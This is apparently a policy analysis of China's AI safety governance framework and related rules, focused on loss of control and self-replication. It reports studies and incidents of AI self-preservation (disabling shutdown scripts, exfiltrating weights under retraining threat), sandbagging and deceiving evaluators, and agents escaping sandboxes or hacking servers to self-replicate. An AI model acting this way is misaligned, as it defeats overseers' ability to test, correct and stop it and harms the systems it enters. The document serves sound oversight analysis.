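The proposed assessment system could involve outside testers. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China's emerging system relies partly on security assessments and outside testing. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as the American developer Anthropic has advocated. Such monitors could also see models that a company uses internally but does not submit for testing, which outside testers may miss.

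The lack of rules for agents that do AI research matters most for self-improvement. Approval gates, rollback and kill switches would help with such agents, but an agent that helps train its successor could weaken the tests the successor has to pass. A specific rule could bar agents from changing those tests or require a person to review each change.

A defender of the framework could reply that principles should leave such details to later standards. Sheehan and Singer describe technical standards as a light form of control that experts can revise often and develop with companies, which suits thresholds and test procedures. In a state broadcaster's interview about version 3.0 (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng similarly called the framework a yardstick that regulators could use to assess companies.

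This reply is convincing for numbers and procedures, but less so for subjects the framework leaves out. TC260 planned standards to implement version 1.0, so a risk the framework does not mention is less likely to get a standard. The drafters could have named AI-run research as a concern in one sentence, without setting any thresholds.

Later guidance has only partly filled the gaps. TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, issued a week after Framework 2.0, mention frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide from January, deals with the security of AI applications. A May 2026 policy on AI agents is more relevant. Outlook India reports that it lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and tells developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. The policy could cover an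 agent doing research inside a laboratory, but only if regulators count research as operation.

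## How did the treatment of loss of control change from version 1.0 to version 3.0?

All three versions warn that AI could escape human control. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 describe a future AI that copies itself and competes with people for power. Version 3.0 adds behaviour that developers have reportedly already seen, such as models deceiving the people who test them, and sets out controls for AI agents. Its preface also identifies recursive self-improvement as a trend that needs watching.

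| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | AI may acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control | The same steps after an unexpected leap in intelligence | Models may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive testers and refuse instructions; AI may escape human control |
| Place in the risk categories | Application risks, under "ethical risks" | Derivative risks | Inherent risks (model behaviour), application risks (agents) and derivative risks (escape from human control) |
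| Countermeasure | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control, tests for loss-of-control risk, human control at critical stages | For agents: identities, minimal permissions, human approval and retirement procedures |
| Stage | Operation | Research and development onwards | For agents: from the issue of an identity to retirement |
| Self-improvement | Not mentioned | Not in the warning | Named in the preface |

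### The sentence in version 1.0

The framework has included self-replication since its first version in 2024. Under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", TC260 wrote that, as AI develops quickly, there is a risk of it acquiring external resources on its own, replicating itself, becoming self-aware, seeking external power and "attempting to seize control from humans".

"There is a risk" in version 1.0 probably sounds firmer than "cannot rule out" in version 2.0 only because of translation. Outlook India, drawing on Reuters, reports that version 1.0 also said such a development could not be ruled out.

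A table at the end of version 1.0 matches each risk with a technical countermeasure. The countermeasure for uncontrollable AI is to equip systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, with efficient emergency controls. This countermeasure fits the risk poorly because it depends on where people use a system rather than on what the system can do. A hospital would need emergency controls for its diagnostic software, while a laboratory training a far more capable model might not need any.

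The guidelines for developers in version 1.0 were more useful, although the table did not link them to this risk. They advised developers to find reliable alignment methods, run regular safety tests, try out models in sandboxes (isolated test environments) and write detailed reports on the results. They also advised developers to make sure that commercial versions could be rolled back to an earlier version. Version 1.0 therefore already included regular testing and rollback, and version 2.0 added advice to test for loss of control in particular.

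Version 1.0 also proposed a register of AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold". These systems would need safety protections throughout their life cycle, including research and development. Version 1.0 gave no figure for the threshold and listed the proposal under the management of AI applications, so the proposal might not have covered an unreleased model. It would still have tied safeguards to capability. Published accounts of version 2.0 do not report such a link.

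### Did version 1.0 have "derivative" risks?

Version 1.0 has only two categories, inherent risks and application risks, and uncontrollable AI is the last of the application risks. SESEC and Jiang are therefore right that the category of derivative risks was new in version 2.0, and Geopolitechs is mistaken.

Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who commented on version 3.0 for state television, describes the same sequence in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He says version 2.0 added derivative risks such as challenges to employment and ethics. But version 1.0 already had a heading for ethical risks, and the text under it mentioned changing views on employment. Version 2.0 put some existing concerns in a new category, which may explain the mistake about version 1.0.

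Moving loss of control to a different category added no requirements for developers. Version 2.0 made a larger change by adding a mention of the leap in intelligence, a principle on preventing loss of control, and safeguards against it.

### Misbehaviour during ordinary tasks

TC260 released version 3.0 at the opening of China's cybersecurity week in Jinan. According to Xinhua, the institutions that wrote it under the CAC's guidance included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. The South Korean news site OhmyNews reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies contributed.

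TC260 added a risk called 行为偏离预期 ("behaviour departs from expectations"). It warns that a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections to complete a task. The model may also deceive evaluators, hide its real capability or refuse users' instructions.

A box below this entry gives examples from industry reports, without naming any models or companies. Besides the models that disabled their shutdown scripts, it describes models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. To get higher test scores, others exploited flaws in the test environment to break out of it and enter real systems. The last example resembles a July 2026 incident, mentioned by Outlook India, in which escaped agents from the American developer OpenAI intruded into Hugging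 Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

This entry differs in substance from the older warning, in which AI acquired outside resources in a future where it might also become self-aware and seek power. In version 3.0, simply being given a task can lead a model to this behaviour. For example, a model told to get the highest possible score on a set of maths problems might break into the server that holds the answers because this is the quickest way to a perfect score, without any self-awareness or desire for power. Version 3.0 also lists the behaviour as an inherent risk of models, whereas version 2.0 placed its warning among the derivative risks.

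The evidence in the box is harder to assess because the box does not specify whether the models refused to shut down in normal use or in tests designed to provoke a refusal. It attributes this behaviour only to "individual models" (个别模型). The examples show such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

The regular testing that version 2.0 advises is less reliable if a model does worse on purpose when it recognises a test, because a laboratory could wrongly conclude that the model cannot copy itself. The framework itself says that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations.

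### Separate entries for agents and robots

Version 3.0 gives AI agents and embodied AI (robots and other machines with a physical body) their own entries among the application risks. Wen told CCTV News that since late 2025 large models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Version 2.0 had already addressed agents, and a legal commentary, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, bases its definition of an agent partly on that version.

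The entry on agents covers identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. Many of the examples involve attackers, who might steal an agent's credentials or plant false information in its memory. The part on planning is closer to loss of control, because an agent can misunderstand what its user wants or stray from its task without outside interference.

Another entry, on cybersecurity, goes further and warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack, carry out the attack and break into other systems. In severe cases, this could cause sudden, widespread incidents.

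The risks of embodied AI are mostly more familiar. A robot might misjudge its surroundings, injure someone or encourage emotional dependence. Here 失控 refers to a single machine that goes out of control and may disrupt a whole group, as when one faulty warehouse robot blocks the others. Staff could usually regain control by cutting the power. Wen explains the separate entries by saying that actions in virtual space now have physical effects. Those effects make failures more dangerous but not necessarily harder to stop.

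### The appendix on managing agents

Version 3.0 has a new appendix on managing the risks of agents. According to OhmyNews, each agent should have a unique identity and only the permissions it needs (the principle of least privilege), and a person should approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to the way a company hires, authorises, supervises and dismisses its staff.

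If a laboratory used 50 agents to test training methods, giving each a separate identity would let engineers see in the logs which agent changed a file. Each agent's permissions might let it read the training code and use eight processors, but not connect to outside servers. An agent would need an engineer's approval before changing the tests for the next model if the laboratory classed this as a high-risk operation.

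The retirement procedure also helps against self-replication. If an agent had started a copy of itself on one of the laboratory's servers, a search for leftover processes could find it. The search would not find a copy on an outside server, so the restricted permissions would have to prevent the agent from copying itself there.

These measures are more specific than the kill switches and human control that version 2.0 recommended. They also have some technical basis already, since China has issued a national standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, according to OhmyNews.

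Version 3.0 lists deception and refusal to obey as risks of models, so OhmyNews overstates the change when it concludes that the unit of governance has moved from the model to the actor. The appendix adds controls on what agents may do that would work as well for an internal research agent as for a public product. These controls offer less protection against a model that is still in training and has not yet received an identity or permissions.

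### Is self-improvement now named?

The preface to version 3.0 now names self-improvement. It states that AI has "already shown" (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. This is a bolder claim than version 2.0's warning about self-replication, which concerned the future.

The preface gives no figures to support the claim. It also does not distinguish between a model that writes some of the code for its successor and one that runs the whole research process. Axios reported a month earlier that the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement. Both accounts can be right if the preface is describing a trend that has begun but is not complete.

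Naming the trend is a substantive change, because version 2.0 did not specify what would cause the leap in intelligence it described. But the preface calls only for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕), which a developer could satisfy without changing anything.

The framework does not list AI-run AI research among the inherent risks or the risks of agents. The closest entry concerns synthetic data, which AI systems generate and developers use to train other models. The concern there is that errors will build up over successive rounds and make models worse. The framework does not discuss the danger that an AI system might make its successors more capable faster than people can check them.

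### What survives from version 2.0

In version 3.0, the principle on preventing loss of control keeps its title and the requirement that AI "always" remain under human control, but the rest is different. Version 2.0 referred to loss-of-control risks that threaten humanity's survival and development. Version 3.0 starts with loss of control over agents' behaviour and calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

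Version 3.0 moves the concern about human survival to the principle on inclusiveness and prudence, which calls for prompt action against risks to humanity's survival and development. It also proposes studying shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The call for laws matters more than the move, because it suggests that the drafters do not expect voluntary measures to be enough.

Version 3.0 also keeps the category of derivative risks, which includes escape from human control. It is less clear whether it keeps the sentence about self-replication and self-awareness. The introduction to the risk categories mentions only escape from human control, and OhmyNews does not mention self-replication in its comparison of the two editions.

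Risk grading also remains, with five levels according to OhmyNews. The criteria still include scale of use, so a powerful research agent with few users could receive a low grade.

### Did the research-stage measures grow stricter?

Version 3.0 shows some signs of stricter testing, but no clear sign of stricter limits on research. Like the earlier editions, it has guidelines for research and development. These guidelines take up about two pages of the Chinese text, compared with nine for the appendix on agents.

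In a report by 央视新闻, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described testing that continues throughout the process and adapts as the technology changes. The testing combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The report also says that companies should build safety into every stage of a product's life, from design and development to withdrawal.

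Outside checks would be a real improvement if they covered unreleased models. An outside tester has less reason than the company to judge a model safe, especially when a competitor is close to a release. But Li does not say whether the checks would begin before release, and a report about "products" might not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

None of the reports from 央视新闻, China Daily and OhmyNews mentions a capability threshold, a condition for stopping a training run or a duty to report dangerous laboratory test results. These reports are short and may leave out measures that the guidelines contain. However, OhmyNews covers the agent appendix in some detail and compares the new edition with version 2.0, so it had good reason to mention any rule for halting the training of a dangerous model.

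## What evidence is there of self-replication and self-improvement in AI systems?

AI systems have made working copies of themselves in laboratory tests, mostly because researchers told them to. Evidence that they do this unprompted is weaker and depends on how researchers word the task. The main experiments did not test whether a copy could survive on the open internet. Most of the evidence for self-improvement comes from developers' own figures, which show AI systems doing a growing share of AI research under human supervision.

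### Copying on instruction

In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University told two AI systems to replicate themselves on the computer they were running on, and gave no help once a trial had begun. One system used Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other Alibaba's Qwen2.5, both of which anyone can download. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* reports that the Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine of ten, and that neither ever refused. One success is enough to show that a system can replicate itself, but ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since five successes are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81% (at 95% confidence).

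One attempt failed because the system shut down the process running its own model in response to a suspected technical conflict. This suggests that the system was not trying to survive.

The Fudan group then tested 32 systems, again with ten trials each. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 replicated at least once and that the best did so in 70% of trials. Some passages give the number as nine instead of 11, without explaining the difference. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. Success rates rose with scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability, with a correlation of 0.69. General ability could therefore account for about half of the variation between systems, so replication looks partly like a by-product of being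 good at ordinary computer work.

These results conflicted with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported that their stronger models failed at related tasks. The Fudan researchers attribute the difference largely to scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and run commands. Theirs made the model plan three steps ahead and list what it still needed to know. They published its design, and complain that the American companies released too little detail for others to repeat their tests. The success rates therefore measure the model and its scaffolding together. The researchers defend this by saying that the scaffolding was general-purpose and contained no procedure for replication, and that safety tests should look for the most a system can do. This is a good argument if the question is how dangerous a model could become, because anyone who downloads the model can add scaffolding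 too.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the component skills separately. Its *RepliBench* has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering the skills of obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's parameters, setting up copies and keeping them running. None of the seven models it tested could do everything. The best model had a better-than-even chance of passing at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when only the hardest versions were counted. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would meet it if the attempts are independent.

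Performance has improved quickly since then. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, cite the institute's finding that replication capability in its controlled tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also ran their own tests at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. They told ten models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy there. Six of the models show the range of results:

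| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model because their own parameters stay on their developers' servers. Strictly speaking, only the Qwen models replicated themselves.

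Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their headline rates, which makes sense for measuring ability. The last column better shows how often a request produced a copy. However, refusals offer little lasting protection in models that anyone can download, since users can remove safety training by training the model further.

The success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 in nine months, with most of the increase in the last three (Opus 4.5 was at 16%). These figures may exaggerate how suddenly the models improved, because moderate progress on every step of the task can greatly increase the overall success rate. Air and colleagues divide the task into eight milestones. If all eight were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate at each one from 80% to 97.5% would raise the overall rate from 17% to 82%.

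In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, across four countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave a single instruction at the start and had prepared a vulnerable server for each step. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) reported the claim that this was the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication. The Fudan group had already made a similar claim, so the new result was that the systems broke into the machines they copied themselves to.

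Anthropic has since published its own tests. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese developer Zhipu) and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests that left out some of the usual security steps. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the whole process, Reuters reports. Qwen3.6-27B is below that size but succeeded in a third of the Palisade runs it did not refuse, so whether a small model can replicate depends a good deal on the test.

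### Copying without an instruction

Critics of these studies often object that a system which copies itself on command is only following orders. Pan and colleagues reply that the instruction kept the experiment under control and simulated one from a malicious user. They add that the ability is dangerous even in a system not inclined to use it, because a malicious user could tell it to. This reply addresses misuse, but not a system copying itself on its own initiative, which is what Framework 2.0 warns of.

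Pan and colleagues report one case of self-replication that they classify as unprompted. They asked a system to read an upgrade notice, and to try to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing processes. According to the notice, the old version would shut down permanently, and the system copied itself to another machine. But a request to keep the system running comes close to an instruction to replicate when the alternative is permanent shutdown. Pan and colleagues tried this scenario with only one model and give no success rate for it.

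The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory studied the question more systematically. It had already dropped explicit instructions from the replication test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) to see what would trigger replication. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) then tested 21 models in two situations, with ten trials of each. The 21 include three models that they tested both with and without a reasoning mode. In one situation, an agent had to keep an online service fast during heavy traffic. In the other, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process gradually shut it down. The instructions mentioned neither copying nor replication.

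Zhang and colleagues count replication as uncontrolled when an agent makes more copies than the task needs. Their risk score combines three quantities:

Risk = R × (0.5 × O + 0.5 × A)

R is the share of trials in which the agent made at least one copy, O is the share in which it made too many, and A is the total number of copies, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The score distinguishes between models with the same success rate. In heavy traffic, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both copied themselves in all ten trials. Claude never made too many copies and scored 0.05, while Qwen made too many in every trial and scored 1.

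Under the threat of shutdown, Claude made too many copies in nine of ten trials and Qwen in none, reversing their order under heavy traffic. A company that tested the models only in heavy traffic would have misjudged which one was more likely to make too many copies when threatened with shutdown.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Their full results suggest that this description is too strong. In heavy traffic, 14 of the 21 agents made too many copies at least once, but only seven did so in at least half of their trials. Under threat of shutdown, the figures were 11 and eight.

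"Replication" here also includes some fairly ordinary behaviour. The agents had permission to start copies, and doing so was the right response to heavy traffic. For closed models, a copy was only a second agent program using the same model on the developer's servers. The developer could have stopped all of these copies at once by switching off the model.

Seven of the 21 models at least once set up their service outside the part that was being shut down, which was the behaviour closest to an escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in seven of ten trials. But the task was to keep the service available, and the researchers counted this as success, so the behaviour does not necessarily reflect a wish to survive.

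A further test raises more concern about relying on instructions as a safeguard. Zhang and colleagues told four of the models that they were not permitted to use the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself altogether, and OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two trials out of ten, down from nine. Qwen3-32B, without its reasoning mode, still copied itself in nine. Zhang and colleagues praise the Claude models in general for obeying, but their figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten trials.

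The researchers then added a warning that failure would mean shutdown, and o4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials instead of two. One extra trial is too little evidence for the "concerning tendency" they see to disregard limits when survival is at stake. The laboratory used the shutdown scenario again in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), so repeated testing may eventually show whether such threats have an effect.

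Some of the clearest evidence of AI systems acting against a developer's wishes comes from a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, which Air and colleagues cite. The experimenters trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then moved its own parameters out, which is only part of self-replication, in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

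By contrast, the AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, according to Air and colleagues. The findings are compatible, since models sometimes try to copy themselves when researchers set up a situation that gives them a reason to, but there is little sign that they do so without one.

### Easy targets and survival outside a laboratory

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the Palisade test environments to "soft jelly". In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he says the outcome might look far less frightening in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues largely accept this. Each server had a single, simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. They reply that their main contribution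 concerns the copying that follows a break-in, and that AI models' hacking abilities are improving separately. This is a fair defence of the study, but a system outside the laboratory would need to both break in and copy itself.

Size is another obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and O'Reilly points out that moving this much data after every break-in would attract attention. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, AI consultant Jeff Watkins considers self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos infeasible for now because of the resources it would need. Air and colleagues respond that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. The objection is therefore weakest inside AI companies, where an extra copy of a model might not stand out.

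A copy also needs suitable hardware. Few servers on the internet have the specialised processors to run these models, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable. This may become easier as small models improve. Anthropic's experiments suggested that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL. That forecast is based on simplified tests, and a model that copied itself to such a device might not be able to do much there.

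To rent computers instead of breaking into them, an AI system would need money and an account. The AI Security Institute found that models could navigate computing providers' websites and handle cryptocurrency. They failed completely at its simulation of banks' identity checks, so they would probably need a human accomplice to use ordinary financial services.

Zhang and colleagues defend simplified tests by comparing them to crash tests, which also leave out most of real traffic. They add that many individual developers run agents without the access controls of a large company. The crash-test comparison is apt, but the replication studies only show what agents do under particular conditions. They don't measure how often those conditions arise, just as crash tests don't measure how often cars collide.

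Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, believes the world is "rapidly approaching" the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Watkins is more worried about criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. The experiments so far fit Watkins's concern better, since a criminal can supply the instruction, the target and the hardware that the researchers supplied. O'Reilly said in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet done this with a locally run language model outside a laboratory.

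### How much AI research do AI systems do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the estimate, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

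In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the research priorities.

The share of the work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster a project goes, because the remaining human work limits the speed. Suppose the work that Claude led had previously taken 26% of a project's time, and Claude now did it instantly. If people took as long as before to do the other 74%, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

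Cunningham and others concluded in a September 2026 analysis that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining, which roughly means that they need ever more human work and computing power to keep going. Anthropic's figures are compatible with this conclusion, because a model can take on much more of the research while the process still depends on people.

The replication studies provide almost no evidence of self-improvement. The Fudan researchers saw "self-improvement potential" in a system that needed about seven rounds to get a small program working and only two for a similar problem later. But the system was using its record of the same session, and the model itself had not changed.

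### Which of the framework's steps have researchers observed?

Researchers have observed several of the steps that Framework 2.0 lists, although usually in situations they had set up. There are a few exceptions. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents also broke into Hugging Face's systems.

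| Step in Framework 2.0 | What researchers or companies have observed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected leap in intelligence | Steep rises in success on particular tasks | New models that human engineers developed |
| Acquiring outside resources | Agents that used computing power or entered systems without permission | Both in tests and in real incidents |
| Self-replication | Working copies, including chains of copies | Mostly on instruction, with access or weak targets that researchers had prepared |
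| Self-awareness | Systems that worked out which files and programs they consisted of | Replication tests; no evidence of experience |
| Seeking power | Agents that made more copies than they needed | Tasks that gave them a reason to make copies |
| Contesting control with humans | Models that got around attempts to shut them down | Tests, some with an instruction to keep running |

Self-replication is the best documented of these steps, but the evidence comes from the most artificial conditions. Fewer controlled studies have examined unauthorised access to resources, but it has already happened outside a test. None of the experiments showed a single system going through the whole sequence, from a jump in ability to a struggle with people for control, on its own initiative.

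## Which binding rules apply once an AI service is offered to the public?

Five sets of rules from the CAC and other government bodies can apply to a public AI service in mainland China. They took effect between March 2022 and July 2026 and cover training data, generated content, labels, personal information and AI's effects on users. Companies whose services can influence public opinion also have to file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment. The published criteria for assessing generative AI do not include self-replication, autonomy or loss of control.

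### Who counts as a public provider

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The quotations are from the English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

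The model's abilities don't affect whether the measures apply. The measures cover a weak chatbot that a company opens to anyone with a phone number, but not a much stronger model that it gives only to its own engineers.

The users' location affects whether the rules apply. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other agencies block or otherwise deal with a foreign service that breaks the rules. By contrast, a Chinese company that served only customers abroad or in Hong Kong would fall outside the wording of Article 2, because the Chinese term for the territory covered, 境内, refers only to the mainland.

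A company can be a provider without having its own app. Article 22 includes companies that offer generative AI through a programmable interface, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. But the measures do not define "the public", so it is less clear whether they would cover a trial with 200 invited testers from outside the company.

The regulators deliberately excluded development and internal use. The April 2023 draft applied to those "developing or using" (研发、利用) generative AI products to serve the mainland public. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that the CAC and its partners narrowed the scope in response to public comments. In their view, the change greatly reduced the compliance burden on model development and reassured firms that wanted to use AI to make their own staff more efficient.

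The draft also mentioned serving the public, so it might not have covered a laboratory without a public product. The final text makes clear that it does not cover such a laboratory. An official explanation of the Interim Measures lists false information, violations of personal information rights, data security and bias as the problems that generative AI had caused. For those problems, it makes sense to regulate only services offered to the public, since a false answer that nobody outside the company sees does little harm.

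### What the Interim Measures require of providers

Many of the duties concern content. Article 4 prohibits, among other things, content that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or spreads false and harmful information. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so a user's request does not remove the company's liability.

If a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting the content, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report to the authorities. Published accounts of Framework 2.0 do not mention this duty to report incidents. The duty would not normally cover a model that tried to copy its own files to another server, because the attempt would not produce illegal content.

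Other clauses require providers to keep what users type confidential, handle complaints and take steps to prevent minors from becoming addicted. Article 13 requires a "safe, stable, and sustained" service. The kind of circuit breaker that Framework 2.0 recommends would deliberately interrupt the service, but a provider has good grounds for having one because the service must be safe.

Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully sourced training data, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also work to make the data more accurate and diverse. Article 8 requires clear rules for manual labeling, training for the labelers, and spot checks of their work.

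Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A general chatbot that discusses politics with millions of people clearly meets this condition, while a tool that removes background noise from recordings probably does not. The condition is based on a service's influence on people, so a highly capable coding agent could be less likely to meet it than a simple chatbot about current affairs.

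During an inspection under Article 19, officials can ask for more than the filing contains, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms on request and give technical help. An inspector could therefore ask whether a public model had shown signs of escaping its test environment, but the measures do not require the provider to have tested for this beforehand.

Penalties come mainly from higher laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, Article 21 lets regulators issue warnings, criticize the provider publicly and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. PwC China (2023) notes that the final text dropped two penalties from the draft, fines and permanent termination of a service. Suspension protects the public from a harmful chatbot, but the company could keep using the same model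 internally.

### How the other four sets of rules apply

The provisions on recommendation algorithms have applied since March 2022 to companies that use algorithms to push online information to users in mainland China. According to Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), also of Han Kun, the provisions cover video feeds, search rankings and shopping recommendations, as well as algorithms that generate content. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations and may not use users' habits to charge them unfair prices. Article 17 of the Interim Measures relies on the filing procedure in these provisions.

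Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023. The term covers deepfakes as well as ordinary text generation and question-and-answer systems. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) applies to the use of this technology to provide internet information services. Some duties also apply to "technical supporters", such as a company that supplies the voice model behind another firm's app. Both service providers and technical supporters must manage training data securely and regularly review their algorithms. They must also carry out a security assessment if they provide tools that edit faces or voices, or tools that generate other material that might affect national security.

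Article 7 of the deep synthesis provisions requires providers to have "safe and controllable technical safeguard measures". The article is about information security rather than control over an autonomous system, and the other measures it lists include user registration, content review, fraud prevention and emergency response. Nothing in the article connects emergency response with a model that resists its operators.

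The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and apply only to online service providers already covered by the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) sets out two kinds of label. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as a notice at the start of a video. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

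An implicit label could help investigators trace a fake video to the service that made it, but it would not help them find an escaped model, because the labels go on what a model generates and not on copies of the model. A copy running outside the provider's control might also produce content without labels.

The newest rules, on human-like interaction, were issued by the CAC and four other bodies on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction. An AI companion that remembers its user's troubles and asks about them every evening would be covered. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives customer service as an example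 of a service that is not covered.

Latham & Watkins lists content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and stronger protection for minors and elderly people. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 13 also requires providers to promptly identify security risks that users face and respond to emergencies. A typical emergency might be a user telling an AI companion about plans for suicide.

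Under Article 3 of the December 2025 draft of the human-like interaction rules, the state is to regulate in a way that prevents 滥用失控, "abuse and loss of control". This is a general aim for regulators and gives providers nothing to test. Commentary has focused on users instead. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names information security and emotional dependence as the growing risks. Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the rules in a Sun Yat-sen University journal and call for an advance risk assessment and better protection that takes users' mental state into account.

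| Rule and start date | Trigger | Main duty | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | Pushing online information to mainland users by algorithm | Filing and assessment for influential services; a way to turn off personalisation | CAC and other agencies | Warnings, orders to correct and limited fines; penalties under higher law |
| Deep synthesis, January 2023 | Using the technology to provide internet information services | Content review, labels, and assessment of certain tools | CAC, telecoms regulators and police | Penalties under other laws, heavier if the consequences are serious |
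| Interim Measures, August 2023 | Providing generative AI to the mainland public | Lawful training data and content; filing and assessment for influential services | CAC and six other bodies | Penalties under higher law; otherwise warnings, orders to correct and suspension |
| Labelling, September 2025 | Being a provider under any of the three rules above | Visible labels and labels in metadata | CAC, telecoms and broadcasting regulators, and police | Penalties under other laws and rules |
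| Human-like interaction, July 2026 | Offering the mainland public continuing emotional interaction with a human-like AI | Safety assessment; protection against addiction and for vulnerable users | CAC and four other bodies | Those available to a departmental rule, plus penalties under higher law |

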